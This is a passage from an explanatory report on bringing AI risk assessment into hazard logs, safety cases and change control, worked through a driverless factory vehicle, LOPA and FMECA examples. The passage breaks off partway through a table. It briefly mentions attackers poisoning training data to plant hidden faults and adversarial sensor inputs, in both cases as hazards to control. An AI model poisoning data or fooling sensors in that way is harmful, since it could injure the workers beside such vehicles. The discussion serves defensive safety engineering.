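# Integrating AI risk assessment into safety cases and engineering change processes

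## Risk assessments, safety cases and change control: what each one does

Engineers who build systems that can kill people, such as aircraft, railway signals and chemical plants, rely on three connected practices. In a risk assessment, they look for the ways a system could cause harm and judge how serious each one is. In a safety case, they argue from evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Change control is the procedure they follow before anyone alters the system, so that the change does not invalidate that argument. These practices are decades older than modern machine learning. Engineers now have to apply them to systems with a component that learned its behaviour from data, and they disagree about how well the practices work for such systems.

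A small driverless factory vehicle shows how the practices fit together. It carries pallets between a storeroom and an assembly line, along aisles where people also walk. A trained model reads the vehicle's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and sets the steering and speed. A separate safety scanner near the floor runs ordinary software and cuts power to the motor when something comes too close. This scanner is a guard, which is a conventional, separately assured protection that limits what the AI component's output can cause.

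### Hazards, controls and the hazard log

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. One hazard is that the vehicle is moving towards a person it has not detected. The collision that might follow is the accident. A wrong output from the model is a cause of the hazard rather than a hazard itself, because the vehicle may be parked or the scanner may stop it. Other causes include dirt on the lidar and low sun through a loading door that washes out the camera image.

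Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", but notes that people often express it as likelihood combined with consequence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK defence ministry's science laboratory (Dstl), says exposure matters too. Forty vehicles running day and night will hurt more people than one vehicle on a single shift, even if each has the same chance of failing in any given hour.

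A control is a design feature, protection or procedure that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful. The scanner, a speed limit and a painted walkway are all controls. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. In UK practice it has to be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that reducing it further would take effort out of proportion to the benefit.

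Engineers turn controls into safety requirements, which are testable statements of what the system or a component must do to control a hazard. An example is "The vehicle shall always come to rest before it touches a person standing in its path." "The vehicle shall be careful around people" would not qualify, because no test could show whether the vehicle met it. Dstl identifies requirements containing "always" or "never" as especially useful for assurance.

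An assessment of an AI system produces findings, each recording a single risk or weakness. For example, a tester might report that the model often misses people who are crouching. To judge how much this matters, someone has to connect it to a hazard, check which controls already cover it and decide whether the residual risk is still tolerable. This work belongs in the hazard log, the maintained record of hazards and their causes, controls, owners and status.

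A simple log fits on a page. CAA's *Hazard Log Template*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, has only seven columns. The Ministry of Defence's version, in ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022) (ASEMS is the ministry's safety management system for buying equipment), adds a unique reference for each hazard, links to the accidents it could cause, and pointers to the design documents and the full analysis. An entry for the vehicle that draws on both might look like this:

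| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | H-04 |
| Hazard | Vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected |
| Causes | Model misses a crouching person; glare in camera; dirt on lidar |
| Possible accident | Vehicle strikes a worker |
| Controls in place | Safety scanner; speed limit; marked walkways |
| Current risk | Severity, likelihood, and whether the result is tolerable |
| Further controls | Screen on the loading door; more crouching figures in the training data |
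| Residual risk | The same three judgements, with the further controls working |
| Owners and dates | A named person and a deadline for each control |
| Status | Open |
| References | Hazard analysis, changed drawings, test reports |

Projects assign owners to controls rather than to hazards because, according to ASEMS, one hazard usually has controls of several kinds. A contractor may own a design change, for example, while the training department owns the staff briefing. ASEMS describes it as best practice to keep a hazard open until someone has confirmed that every action is complete. The administrator closes entries rather than deleting them, and records why, so that later readers can see what the project decided and when. The hazard log also needs an update whenever a change to the design, a procedure or the operating environment reveals a new hazard.

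### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The argument applies only to the stated use and setting, so a case for a vehicle in one dry, well-lit hall does not show that the vehicle is safe in the loading yard outside.

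The case has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the scanner stops the vehicle before contact". Evidence is an objective item offered in support of a claim, such as a report of stopping-distance tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Borrowing from logic, SCSC calls an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound only if its premises are also true. For example, suppose the argument is that the scanner stops the vehicle for anything in its field of view, everyone in the aisle is in that field, and so the vehicle stops for everyone in the aisle. This argument is valid, but if a worker leans in from a rack above the scanner's beam, the second premise is false and the argument is unsound.

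The minimum contents that ASEMS lists include evidence that the project has met every safety requirement, or has adequate mitigation where it has not, and that the people in key safety roles were competent. Each derived requirement must also be traceable to and from its source. Traceability means recorded links that a reader can follow from a hazard to its controls, requirements, tests and claims, and back.

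Safety cases in plain prose get hard to follow once they have hundreds of claims, so many engineers draw them. They commonly use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle is a goal (a claim), a parallelogram is a strategy (how the goals below support the goal above), and a circle is a solution (a reference to evidence). A separate shape marks context, which sets the scope of a claim. An oval marked "A" is an assumption, which the author deliberately leaves without support. Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and hollow ones mean "in the context of". The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim could then end up supporting itself.

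A fragment for the vehicle might contain these elements:

- Goal G1: The vehicle is acceptably safe to carry pallets in the east hall.
- Context C1, attached to G1: East hall, dry floor, normal lighting, briefed staff.
- Strategy S1, under G1: Argument over each hazard in the hazard log.
- Assumption A1, attached to S1: The hazard log contains all credible hazards.
- Goal G2, under S1: The residual risk from hazard H-04 is tolerable.
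- Goal G3, under G2: The model detects people in the aisle early enough for the vehicle to stop.
- Solution Sn1, under G3: Detection test report for the current model.
- Goal G4, under G2: The scanner stops the vehicle before contact with anything in its field of view.
- Solution Sn2, under G4: Stopping-distance test report.

Each of the other hazards would have its own goal beside G2. A hollow diamond under a goal would mean that its argument is still to be written.

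With a diagram like this, a reviewer can challenge specific points, such as whether the tests behind Sn1 included crouching people and who checked A1. SCSC says that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. Authors who find evidence against a claim are supposed to amend the claim or the argument, and to use the case when they make decisions. Otherwise it becomes the sort of box-ticking that the official review of the 2006 Nimrod aircraft accident criticised.

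The drawing also shows which parts of the argument a change affects. In GSN, a context applies to the whole argument beneath it, so if the factory starts a night shift with half the lights off, C1 no longer describes the hall and everything under G1 needs to be reviewed. If a supplier retrains the model, the change affects less of the argument. Sn1 reports on the old model, so it no longer supports G3, but G4 and Sn2 remain valid.

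### Change control

Change control starts from a baseline, the approved set of versions that the safety case applies to. For the vehicle, the baseline covers the model, data, software, hardware and documents. SCSC wants the safety case to be under change control too, so that readers can tell the current version from an obsolete one.

Suppose pallets keep knocking the lidar, and the maintenance team wants to mount it 20 centimetres higher. Before moving it, the team files a change request, which is a formal proposal to alter the baseline. The request describes the change, gives the reason for it and lists the vehicles it covers.

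The next step is impact analysis, in which an engineer follows the trace links to find which hazards, requirements, tests and claims the change affects. The beam of a higher lidar may pass over a crouching worker, which is relevant to H-04. The detection tests used the old mounting, so Sn1 would no longer describe the vehicle in the hall. The model was also trained on lidar readings taken at the old height, which is easy to miss because moving a bracket looks purely mechanical.

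Someone with the authority to accept the risk then approves the request, rejects it or sends it back for more work. After approval, the team makes the change on a test vehicle and verifies it, which means checking it against the specification. Dstl's phrase for this is "did we build the thing right?" Here the team would repeat the detection tests at the new height, with crouching figures among the targets, and retrain the model if it did badly.

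The team releases the change only after this. It updates the hazard log and the safety case, records a new baseline and puts the altered vehicles to work. Projects sometimes go ahead with information missing, and ASEMS allows for this through "caveats", which limit use until the missing information is available. For example, a factory might keep the altered vehicles to one aisle for a month. Under the ministry's guidance, managers should consider how to tell people about the limit, how to enforce it, whether it creates a new hazard, and whether several limits might interact badly.

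### Flixborough and Piper Alpha

Past accidents help explain why this paperwork exists. On 27 March 1974, staff at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England found that a reactor had cracked and was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They fitted a temporary pipe around the reactor so that production could continue, according to The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974*. On 1 June the pipe ruptured. *Safety under scrutiny*, by Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, describes the explanation the inquiry accepted as most likely, in which the rupture released 10 to 15 tonnes of boiling cyclohexane. The explosion killed 28 workers and injured 36 others on the site, and 53 injuries were reported off the site. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* that the toll would have been higher on a weekday, when the main office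 block would have been occupied.

The government ordered a formal investigation, published as the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975). The court of inquiry blamed a modification that had destroyed the integrity of a well-built plant. Staff had done only limited calculations on the bypass, and none on how its bent shape and flexible joints would behave under load. Turney writes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the disaster led to a major change in how companies designed and ran hazardous plants and how the state regulated them. The resulting discipline, which process engineers call management of change, requires an engineering review for temporary pipes as well as permanent ones.

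Safety cases go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. They became a legal duty offshore after explosions and fires on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990). Until then inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on every platform. Under the new system, described in Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), each operator had to identify the hazards on its own platform and show that it could work safely. Regulations of 1992 put some of Cullen's main proposals into law (HSE, 1995). An operator now had to have a safety case accepted for each installation before operations began. Baily (1996), in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, dates full implementation to November 1995.

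### What a learned component alters

Change control and safety cases both depend on trace links, and a learned component weakens those links. In the vehicle's safety scanner, an engineer can trace the requirement to stop through the design to the lines of code that compare a distance with a threshold. The steering model has no equivalent, because training adjusted a large set of numbers until the outputs fitted the examples, and no line of code corresponds to "stop for a crouching person". According to Dstl, the training data for an AI algorithm capture a significant proportion of the requirements, but imprecisely.

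Some of the requirements end up in training settings, which an engineer tracing hazards to code would have no reason to open. For example, training uses a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each error is. The vehicle's loss function should penalize missing a person far more than braking for a shadow, and setting those penalties is a safety decision.

The model is also harder to repair than the scanner. If the scanner fails a test, someone can find the wrong threshold, correct it and work out what else depends on it. Dstl points out that it can be difficult to know how to change a model that fails. The usual remedy is to add training examples and retrain, which can also change the model's behaviour in situations nobody meant to alter.

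More things can change in an AI system. The model changes when the supplier ships a retrained version. The data change when someone corrects labels or adds images, though the effect reaches the vehicle only after the next training run, possibly months later. Dstl wants data under configuration control partly because an attacker who alters a small part of a training set can plant a hidden fault in the model. The operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is approved to work, can change without any engineer being involved. For example, a manager might start a night shift or order work jackets in a new colour, and most managers would not think to file a change request for the jackets.

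The computer also matters, because the one on the vehicle may store numbers less precisely than the one that trained the model. According to Dstl, testing mainly gives confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, so changing any of them means testing again. Taken literally, this would make every model update expensive, and some suppliers update often.

Practitioners disagree about whether existing procedures can handle AI risk. Some think they can, because a model update is a change like any other and a company that follows its change procedure properly will catch the problems that matter. Others want the learned component to have its own safety argument, covering its data, training and tests, as part of the safety case for the whole system. A more sceptical group would rely little on the model and base safety on guards such as a vehicle's scanner. Developers who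 expect to retrain often would rather agree with the approving authority in advance which changes they may make and which tests each change must pass. Some engineers would also link the safety case to live evidence from the system in use, so that a claim is reviewed as soon as the data stop supporting it.

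## Linking assessment findings to remedial guidance

The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists eight kinds of check that a factory could use to assess its driverless vehicles. They include impact assessments, in which people try to anticipate a system's effects on matters such as equality and the environment. Auditors can look for unfair bias in the data and outputs, or check whether the company follows the law and its own policies. Testers can measure performance against fixed benchmarks, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that a system meets a requirement.

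Assessors tend to describe what they find in the terms of their own field, and a finding written this way can be correct without identifying a hazard. For example, a data auditor at the factory might write "training data lacks diversity", a tester "the model detects 91% of crouching people", and a compliance auditor "no record of who approved the image labels".

An incomplete training data set is at most a possible cause of a hazard, because it can do harm only through the behaviour of a model trained on it. Before logging the finding, an engineer has to find out what the data lack. If they contain few crouching people, the finding belongs among the causes of H-04, the hazard that the vehicle is moving towards a person it has not detected. If they contain few shiny floors, the model may mistake a reflection for an obstacle and make the vehicle brake so hard that the pallet slides off, which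 is a different hazard with different controls. If they lack only pictures of the loading yard, where the vehicle never goes, the engineer can record that and close the finding.

Because the approval record is missing, nobody can show that the labels behind the detection tests were correct. This weakens the evidence but does not cause a hazard, so the engineer should note it in the safety case against the test report.

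Inconsistent use of the word "hazard" adds to the confusion. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a "risk source" as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and notes that some standards use "hazard" for essentially the same concept. Under that usage, limited training data would count as a hazard. An engineer who copied a list of risk sources into the hazard log would then have entries that are not linked to any accident and whose severity cannot be judged.

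Engineers therefore need remedial guidance, which is advice on what to do about a given type of finding and what evidence will show it was done. Several organisations publish similar guidance.

### The UK government's toolkit

The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* on 8 September 2026. It is for teams that design, buy or run AI products, mainly in the public sector, and it follows the Orange Book, the government's general guide to managing risk. DSIT supplies an accompanying spreadsheet for recording risks, scores and treatments.

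A team starts with lists of questions in nine categories: finance, legal compliance, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and people and the environment. Some of the questions suit the factory well. The team has to consider whether developers trained the model in conditions that mimic natural drift (under technical robustness), and whether the system could affect anyone's physical well-being or the choice of data could cause safety problems (under people and the environment). A team that answered these questions honestly would probably discover the system's trouble with crouching people.

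Next the team scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The organisation may weight the result if it cares more about some kinds of risk than others. If a risk could have several outcomes, the team either weights them or uses the worst. It then compares the risk with the organisation's appetite for that kind of risk, which is rated on a five-step scale from "averse" to "eager".

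If the risk is too high, DSIT offers four kinds of treatment:

- Avoidance removes the exposure. The factory could keep people out of the aisles altogether.
- Limitation keeps the risk within an acceptable range, for example with a speed limit.
- Transference moves some of the responsibility to a third party, such as the model's supplier.
- Acceptance means doing nothing more, because the risk is already tolerable.

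DSIT also reminds teams to plan their response in case the risk does occur, an option it says they often overlook.

An appendix pairs eleven kinds of AI risk with suggested treatments. "Poor accuracy or performance" has seven, including alerts when results in use differ from earlier test results, stress testing by outside experts, and procedures to bypass or deactivate the system. Another is to warn end users that they must verify the outputs and rely on them at their own risk. This warning doesn't suit the factory, where the person at risk is a worker who has their back to the vehicle and never sees an output, though it may be reasonable for software that drafts letters.

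DSIT asks about physical safety, but none of the eleven headings it lists treatments under is for harm to people, so the factory would have to file the crouching problem under poor accuracy.

### How the toolkit scores a rare death

The scoring scale is a bigger problem for the factory. The lowest likelihood band, "rare", covers everything under 5%, but DSIT does not specify a period. A 4% chance per month would count as "rare" if the team scored by the month, but it comes to about 39% over a year (1 − 0.96¹²), which would score 3 if the team scored by the year.

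Safety engineers work with far smaller probabilities and need to state the period they cover. Suppose the factory's target is at most a one in 100,000 chance per year that its fleet kills someone. Each of its 40 vehicles has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone in a year, so the chance of at least one death across the fleet is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9% per year. That is roughly 3,900 times the target, yet it still scores 1 for likelihood. The score would stay at 1 if the factory fitted scanners that reduced the risk to the target, and also if someone later removed them.

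The impact scale does not mention injury or death at any level, although its "catastrophic" level includes more than 24 hours of downtime, a loss of over £1 million and staff turnover above 8%. A team could still give a fatal collision an impact score of 5, since DSIT advises consulting experts where an impact is hard to quantify. With a likelihood score of 1, the collision's overall score would be 1 × 5 = 5, the same as for an almost certain stoppage of less than an hour.

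DSIT wrote the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* for government departments and presents its likelihood bands only as an example. The bands may work well enough for software that sorts applications. The factory could keep the toolkit's questions but use its own scale, measuring likelihood as a frequency per vehicle per year and severity by injuries. It should not copy the toolkit's scores into the "Current risk" row of the hazard log, because a reader used to safety engineering would take "rare" to mean much rarer than one year in twenty-five.

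### Other pairings of risk and measure

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The Playbook groups these actions by desired outcome, such as being able to shut down a system that isn't behaving as intended, rather than by type of finding. In its *Manage* section, which covers responding to risks, each outcome comes with background, a list of actions and questions for the organisation to answer in its documentation. The actions include monitoring components for drift and retiring systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance.

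NIST pays more attention to physical harm than DSIT's appendix does. It lists physical safety among the risks to prioritise and suggests, for example, limiting the speed of autonomous vehicles. It also recommends using change management to work out the consequences of bypassing or deactivating an AI system. This matters in the factory, where switching off the model could leave a loaded vehicle blocking a fire exit.

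DSIT's advice on bypass procedures is worded nearly the same as NIST's, and both list the same four security countermeasures in the same order. A measure that appears in both therefore probably reflects one opinion rather than two independent ones. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues covers general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks), though they say some of it applies to narrower systems. Each item has a type (risk source or measure), a title and a description. One measure is to document how people collected, labelled and maintained a data set, so that others know its limits before they use it. The catalogue deliberately leaves out when to use each measure so that standards writers can decide that separately. Most of it is in the public domain, so they can copy it. An engineer with the finding "training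 data lacks diversity" could learn from the catalogue what good documentation involves, but would still have to decide whether H-04 called for it.

Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and software safety systems, engineers first give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. They then consult tables of techniques for each stage of the software work, from specification to modification. IEC (2010) made the main guide to selecting techniques normative, meaning it is a formal part of the standard. Teams still have some freedom. Omron, an industrial controls maker, explains that under the equivalent hardware tables a team may leave out a highly recommended technique if it records why.

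The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, specifies what an assessor should check for each requirement. It also quotes the standard's informal scale of rigour. R1 involves few or no objective criteria for accepting a result, as with a field trial. R2 needs objective criteria that can give high confidence, and R3 needs systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The recommended minimum is R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4. A function therefore needs more evidence when more depends on it. DSIT's appendix has no comparable scale.

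These tables were not designed for today's learned models, so an international committee reinterpreted them in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published unaltered as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). "Fault detection", for instance, now includes checking whether operating conditions have shifted or new kinds of object have appeared. Other techniques, such as configuration management, carry over directly. Tracing requirements is harder. The committee notes that if the goal is to detect every pedestrian, it is difficult to define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. Its reinterpretation applies only to AI elements that can comply with existing safety standards, and the vehicle's steering model may not be one of them.

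People can also misread the original tables. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, interprets IEC 61508 as advising against any use of AI above SIL 1. The relevant row in the technical report is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which is a much narrower use, and the committee notes that the row is under review.

### What a usable entry contains

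None of these sources alone gives an engineer everything needed to get from a finding to a control. A usable guidance entry states when it applies, what action to take, which safety requirement the action supports, what evidence the action yields, who owns the action and what risk remains. Engineers need the requirement to test whether the action worked, and the remaining risk to fill in the "Residual risk" row of the hazard log.

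The example below deals with drift, where operating conditions in the hall gradually or suddenly stop resembling those of the original tests. It combines DSIT's alerts, the technical report's checks for shifting conditions and NIST's idea of limiting speed. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Drift in operating conditions |
| Applies when | Lighting, layout, clothing, loads or floor surface differ from those in the approved tests, or the weekly miss rate reaches its limit. A new model or a moved sensor needs a different entry |
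| Hazard to check first | H-04: vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected |
| Action | 1. Set the vehicle to slow down automatically when brightness leaves the tested range. 2. Count misses, meaning times when the scanner stops the vehicle for a person the model had not braked for. 3. Compare the miss rate each week with the rate in the approved tests. If it reaches three times that rate, limit the speed in the affected aisles that day. 4. Find the cause, then file a change request to restore the old conditions, retrain the model or narrow the operating domain |
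| Safety requirement | "The vehicle shall always travel at 0.3 metres per second or less while brightness is outside the tested range" |
| Evidence | Weekly comparisons; report of a trial in which engineers dim the lights and check the vehicle's speed; new detection tests in the changed conditions, with crouching figures |
| Owners | Hall manager for lighting, layout and clothing; safety engineer for the limits and weekly comparison; supplier for retraining |
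| Remaining risk | A change other than brightness may go unnoticed for up to a week. The scanner does not see people above its beam, so the count leaves them out |
| Done when | The dimmed-light trial passes, the weekly comparison is running, and someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk |

Each of these scanner stops is a miss by the model, so staff can count misses without labeling images. The right limit depends on how busy the hall is. Suppose the tests produced one miss per 1,000 encounters with people. A hall with 5,000 encounters a week would expect about five misses, and if misses are independent, the count would reach 15 by chance less than once in 4,000 weeks. In a hall with only 500 encounters a week, two misses would pass the limit, which would happen by chance about one week in eleven. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The quieter hall could compare ten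 weeks at a time instead, but real drift would then take longer to detect.

### Why one finding needs several links

Findings and remedial measures have a many-to-many relationship, so a table with one measure beside each finding would leave out some of the links. Thin training data can contribute both to H-04 and to the hazard of a sliding pallet. For H-04 alone, the factory could add images, lower the speed limit or keep people out of some aisles. The lower speed limit would also help with glare, dirt on the lidar and drift. Similarly, DSIT's appendix lists bypass procedures both for poor accuracy and for the failure of a supplier's component.

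Separate lists of findings and controls make it easy to count the same control more than once. If four findings in the log are marked "covered by the speed limit", the factory still has only one control, and a production manager who raises the limit weakens the protection for all four. With trace links in both directions, anyone who looks up the speed limit can see every finding that relies on it.

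Measures can also create hazards. For example, slower vehicles may queue at a junction, and workers may start squeezing between them. Gipiškis and colleagues note that some measures are sources of risk, so the engineer should also link each measure to any hazard it introduces. Engineers can record these links in adapted hazard worksheets or use the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method that connects known weaknesses of learned components to requirements and measures.

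### Knowing when to stop

A team could complete every entry in every catalogue and still not know whether the vehicle is safe enough. Synoptix, a firm that sells assurance work, raised this objection in *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, a 2025 statement on the website of the technology trade body techUK. Synoptix grants that risk-based methods are good at identifying risks, but asks how a team can tell that more analysis would not uncover another serious one, and therefore when it can stop. It also doubts that a predefined set of controls can cover the peculiarities of each model, data set and use. It would prefer teams to build an evidence-backed argument about the whole system, and cites aerospace and defence as examples to follow.

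Synoptix has a commercial interest in that answer, and its statement describes no project where a catalogue misled people. The objection is still a good one, because a score within the organisation's risk appetite might justify stopping work on one listed risk but cannot show that the list is complete.

The usual reply is that a catalogue is meant to prompt ideas, not to prove that a system is safe. NIST describes its Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" to follow in full. Gipiškis and colleagues do intend their catalogue as a checklist, because checklists make teams less likely to overlook a risk, but they warn that it is not exhaustive. The 61508 Association allows developers to use alternative techniques if the assessor finds them appropriate. On this view, a catalogue helps a team that is worried about crouching workers remember to consider drift as well. Whoever accepts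 the residual risk must still decide, based on the safety case, whether the vehicle is safe enough.

This is a fair description of what the catalogues are for, but people can still misuse them. A manager with a delivery date may treat a list as finished because every box is filled in. The "Done when" row in the drift entry helps a little, since it ties completion to a trial and a named decision. It gives much less support to assumption A1 in the vehicle's safety case, that the hazard log contains all credible hazards. To support A1, the factory has to look beyond the catalogue, for example by asking the people who work in the aisles what they have seen the vehicles do.

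## Carrying one finding through a change and into the safety case

The guidance entry for drift ends with a change request. A published case study of a similar vehicle lets us follow such a request to its end. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies four established risk assessment methods to a small self-driving flatbed that carries materials between machines in a manufacturing cell. Colin Chambers works in HSE's science division, and HSE funded the study. The worksheets are conceptual, and their figures and conclusions do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

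An AI "black box" uses cameras and lidar to steer the vehicle and set its speed. The vehicle resembles the pallet carrier in the earlier examples, except that its main collision scenario includes no safety scanner. Chambers's worksheets end with recommendations, so the later documents in the example below, from the hazard log entry to the revised safety case, and their test figures are illustrative.

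### Four adapted methods

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a system part by part and combines each parameter with a guide word to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. In a chemical plant, "no" and "flow" might make someone think of a blocked pipe. Chambers adds guide words for learned components:

| Guide word | What the vehicle might do | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
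| Misinterpretation | Take a reflective floor for open space | Glare; sensors out of calibration |
| Bias amplification | Miss certain kinds of object, such as dark ones | Too little variety in the training data |
| Overconfidence | Misjudge its clearance and try a risky manoeuvre | Poor validation of the model's confidence scores |
| Drift | Perform worse over time and move erratically | Changing surroundings; ageing equipment |
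| Generalisation failure | Respond badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Few novel situations in training |

SCSC (2025) publishes a separate list of HAZOP guide words for data.

A HAZOP identifies hazards but not their likelihoods, according to HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, so engineers follow it with other methods. It can also understate a hazard's consequences. The worst consequence in Chambers's HAZOP entry for drift is "potential minor collisions", but a later worksheet has drift leading to a collision that could involve people. One of the actions recommended for drift, "adaptive control strategies", needs care because a vehicle that adapts its own control would be altering the baseline without a change request.

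In a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), analysts start from the components and work out how each could fail. Chambers adds failures such as contaminated training data and adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds the sensors inputs designed to fool the model. A fault tree works in the other direction, from an accident back to its causes. Chambers's tree starts with a collision and ends in eleven basic causes, one of which, insufficient or biased training data, appears in two places. A repeated cause like this is a sign that parts that look separate could fail together.

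Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident would get past every protection.

Chambers describes the case study as practical evidence for the adapted methods, but only as a first step suited to simple AI systems. The case study demonstrates the methods but includes no comparison with a team using the old guide words, so it can't show how many more hazards the new ones would find.

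### Ranking failures by multiplied scores

In an FMECA, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. Chambers's worksheet has four entries:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings and may miss a person | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
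| Contaminated training data make the vehicle unpredictable | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Path planner fails to settle on a route | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Attacker's inputs stop the vehicle detecting a real obstacle | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

A team working down this list would deal with the most severe failure last, after a planning fault whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

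Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains what is wrong with the calculation. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank the failures but do not measure the distances between them, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. If the team kept the same order but changed the top severity score from 10 to 20, the attack's number would become 20 × 2 × 8 = 320, and the attack would move from last place to first.

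Krisper also objects that a better detection score lowers the number without reducing the hazard. If the factory cut the attack's detection score from 8 to 4, its number would fall to 80, but an attack that got through would do just as much harm. Detection helps if someone can act on the warning in time, so it deserves some weight, but less than severity.

A manufacturing example from Quality Digest (2020) has the same problem. One fault scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another scores 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, yet the first fault can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance.

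Carmakers have replaced the priority number with tables of "action priority", introduced by AIAG (2019), a North American car industry body, and its German counterpart VDA. The tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Even under the older practice, a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever the priority number, according to Quality Digest. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) also requires teams to assign responsibilities and deadlines for each action and confirm that it worked.

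Some specialists still find priority numbers useful for comparisons. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, used them to compare three ways of checking proton therapy plans against a common baseline. But they concede that a priority number is "not reliably suited for prioritization", particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low, as with the attack on the vehicle. The factory would do better to estimate how often each failure that could kill someone would get past the protections, whatever its priority number.

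### The layer arithmetic

LOPA also relies on multiplication, but of frequencies and probabilities, where the result has a clear meaning. In Chambers's main scenario, drift causes a dangerous navigation error 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Four layers might then prevent a collision:

- An anomaly detector inside the AI system puts the vehicle into a safe state. It fails one time in 10 (0.1).
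- A remote operator overrides the vehicle (0.1).
- A redundant collision avoidance system based on lidar, itself a form of AI, intervenes (0.01).
- An operator presses a hard-wired emergency stop button (0.1).

The collision frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year, or one collision in a million years. The target is one in 100,000 years, so the vehicle appears to be ten times better than required.

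This is correct only if the layers fail independently. Chambers notes that the anomaly detector and the main model could fail together if developers trained them on similar data, but still counts the detector's full credit in the total. If the factory installs lighting unlike anything in those data, the model may misread the aisle and the detector may not flag anything unusual.

Fuel depots have stricter rules, which the Process Safety Leadership Group drew up after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield in England. Under *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. In the simplest form of LOPA, a layer that shares a component with another, such as a sensor or a human operator, gets no separate credit. Chambers, who helped to develop this guidance,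 said in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016) that HSE would not accept credit for operator layers that were not independent. Shared training data can make two layers fail together, as a shared valve can, even though the data are not a component in the same sense.

Removing the detector's credit leaves 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, which is exactly the target, so the margin is gone. The remote override and the stop button both depend on an operator. If the same tired or distracted person is responsible for both, the team should count them once. That gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one collision in 10,000 years, which is ten times the target.

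Removing the whole credit may be too harsh, because the detector would probably catch some errors. Suppose one drift error in ten causes both the model and the detector to fail, and the detector misses a tenth of the rest. Its failure probability is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, instead of 0.1. The fuel storage guidance allows this kind of more detailed analysis, but the factory would first have to measure how often both fail together. Until it does, removing the whole credit is safer.

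Analysts do not always test their assumptions in this way. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to HSE. Some handled dependencies inconsistently, and only one included a sensitivity study, which varied a single input.

### From finding to change request

This result reaches the safety case in eight steps. The table shows who might write each record in a medium-sized factory and what it might contain.

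| Step | Who writes it | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | Assessment team | F-07: Navigation model and anomaly detector share training data, so drift can defeat both |
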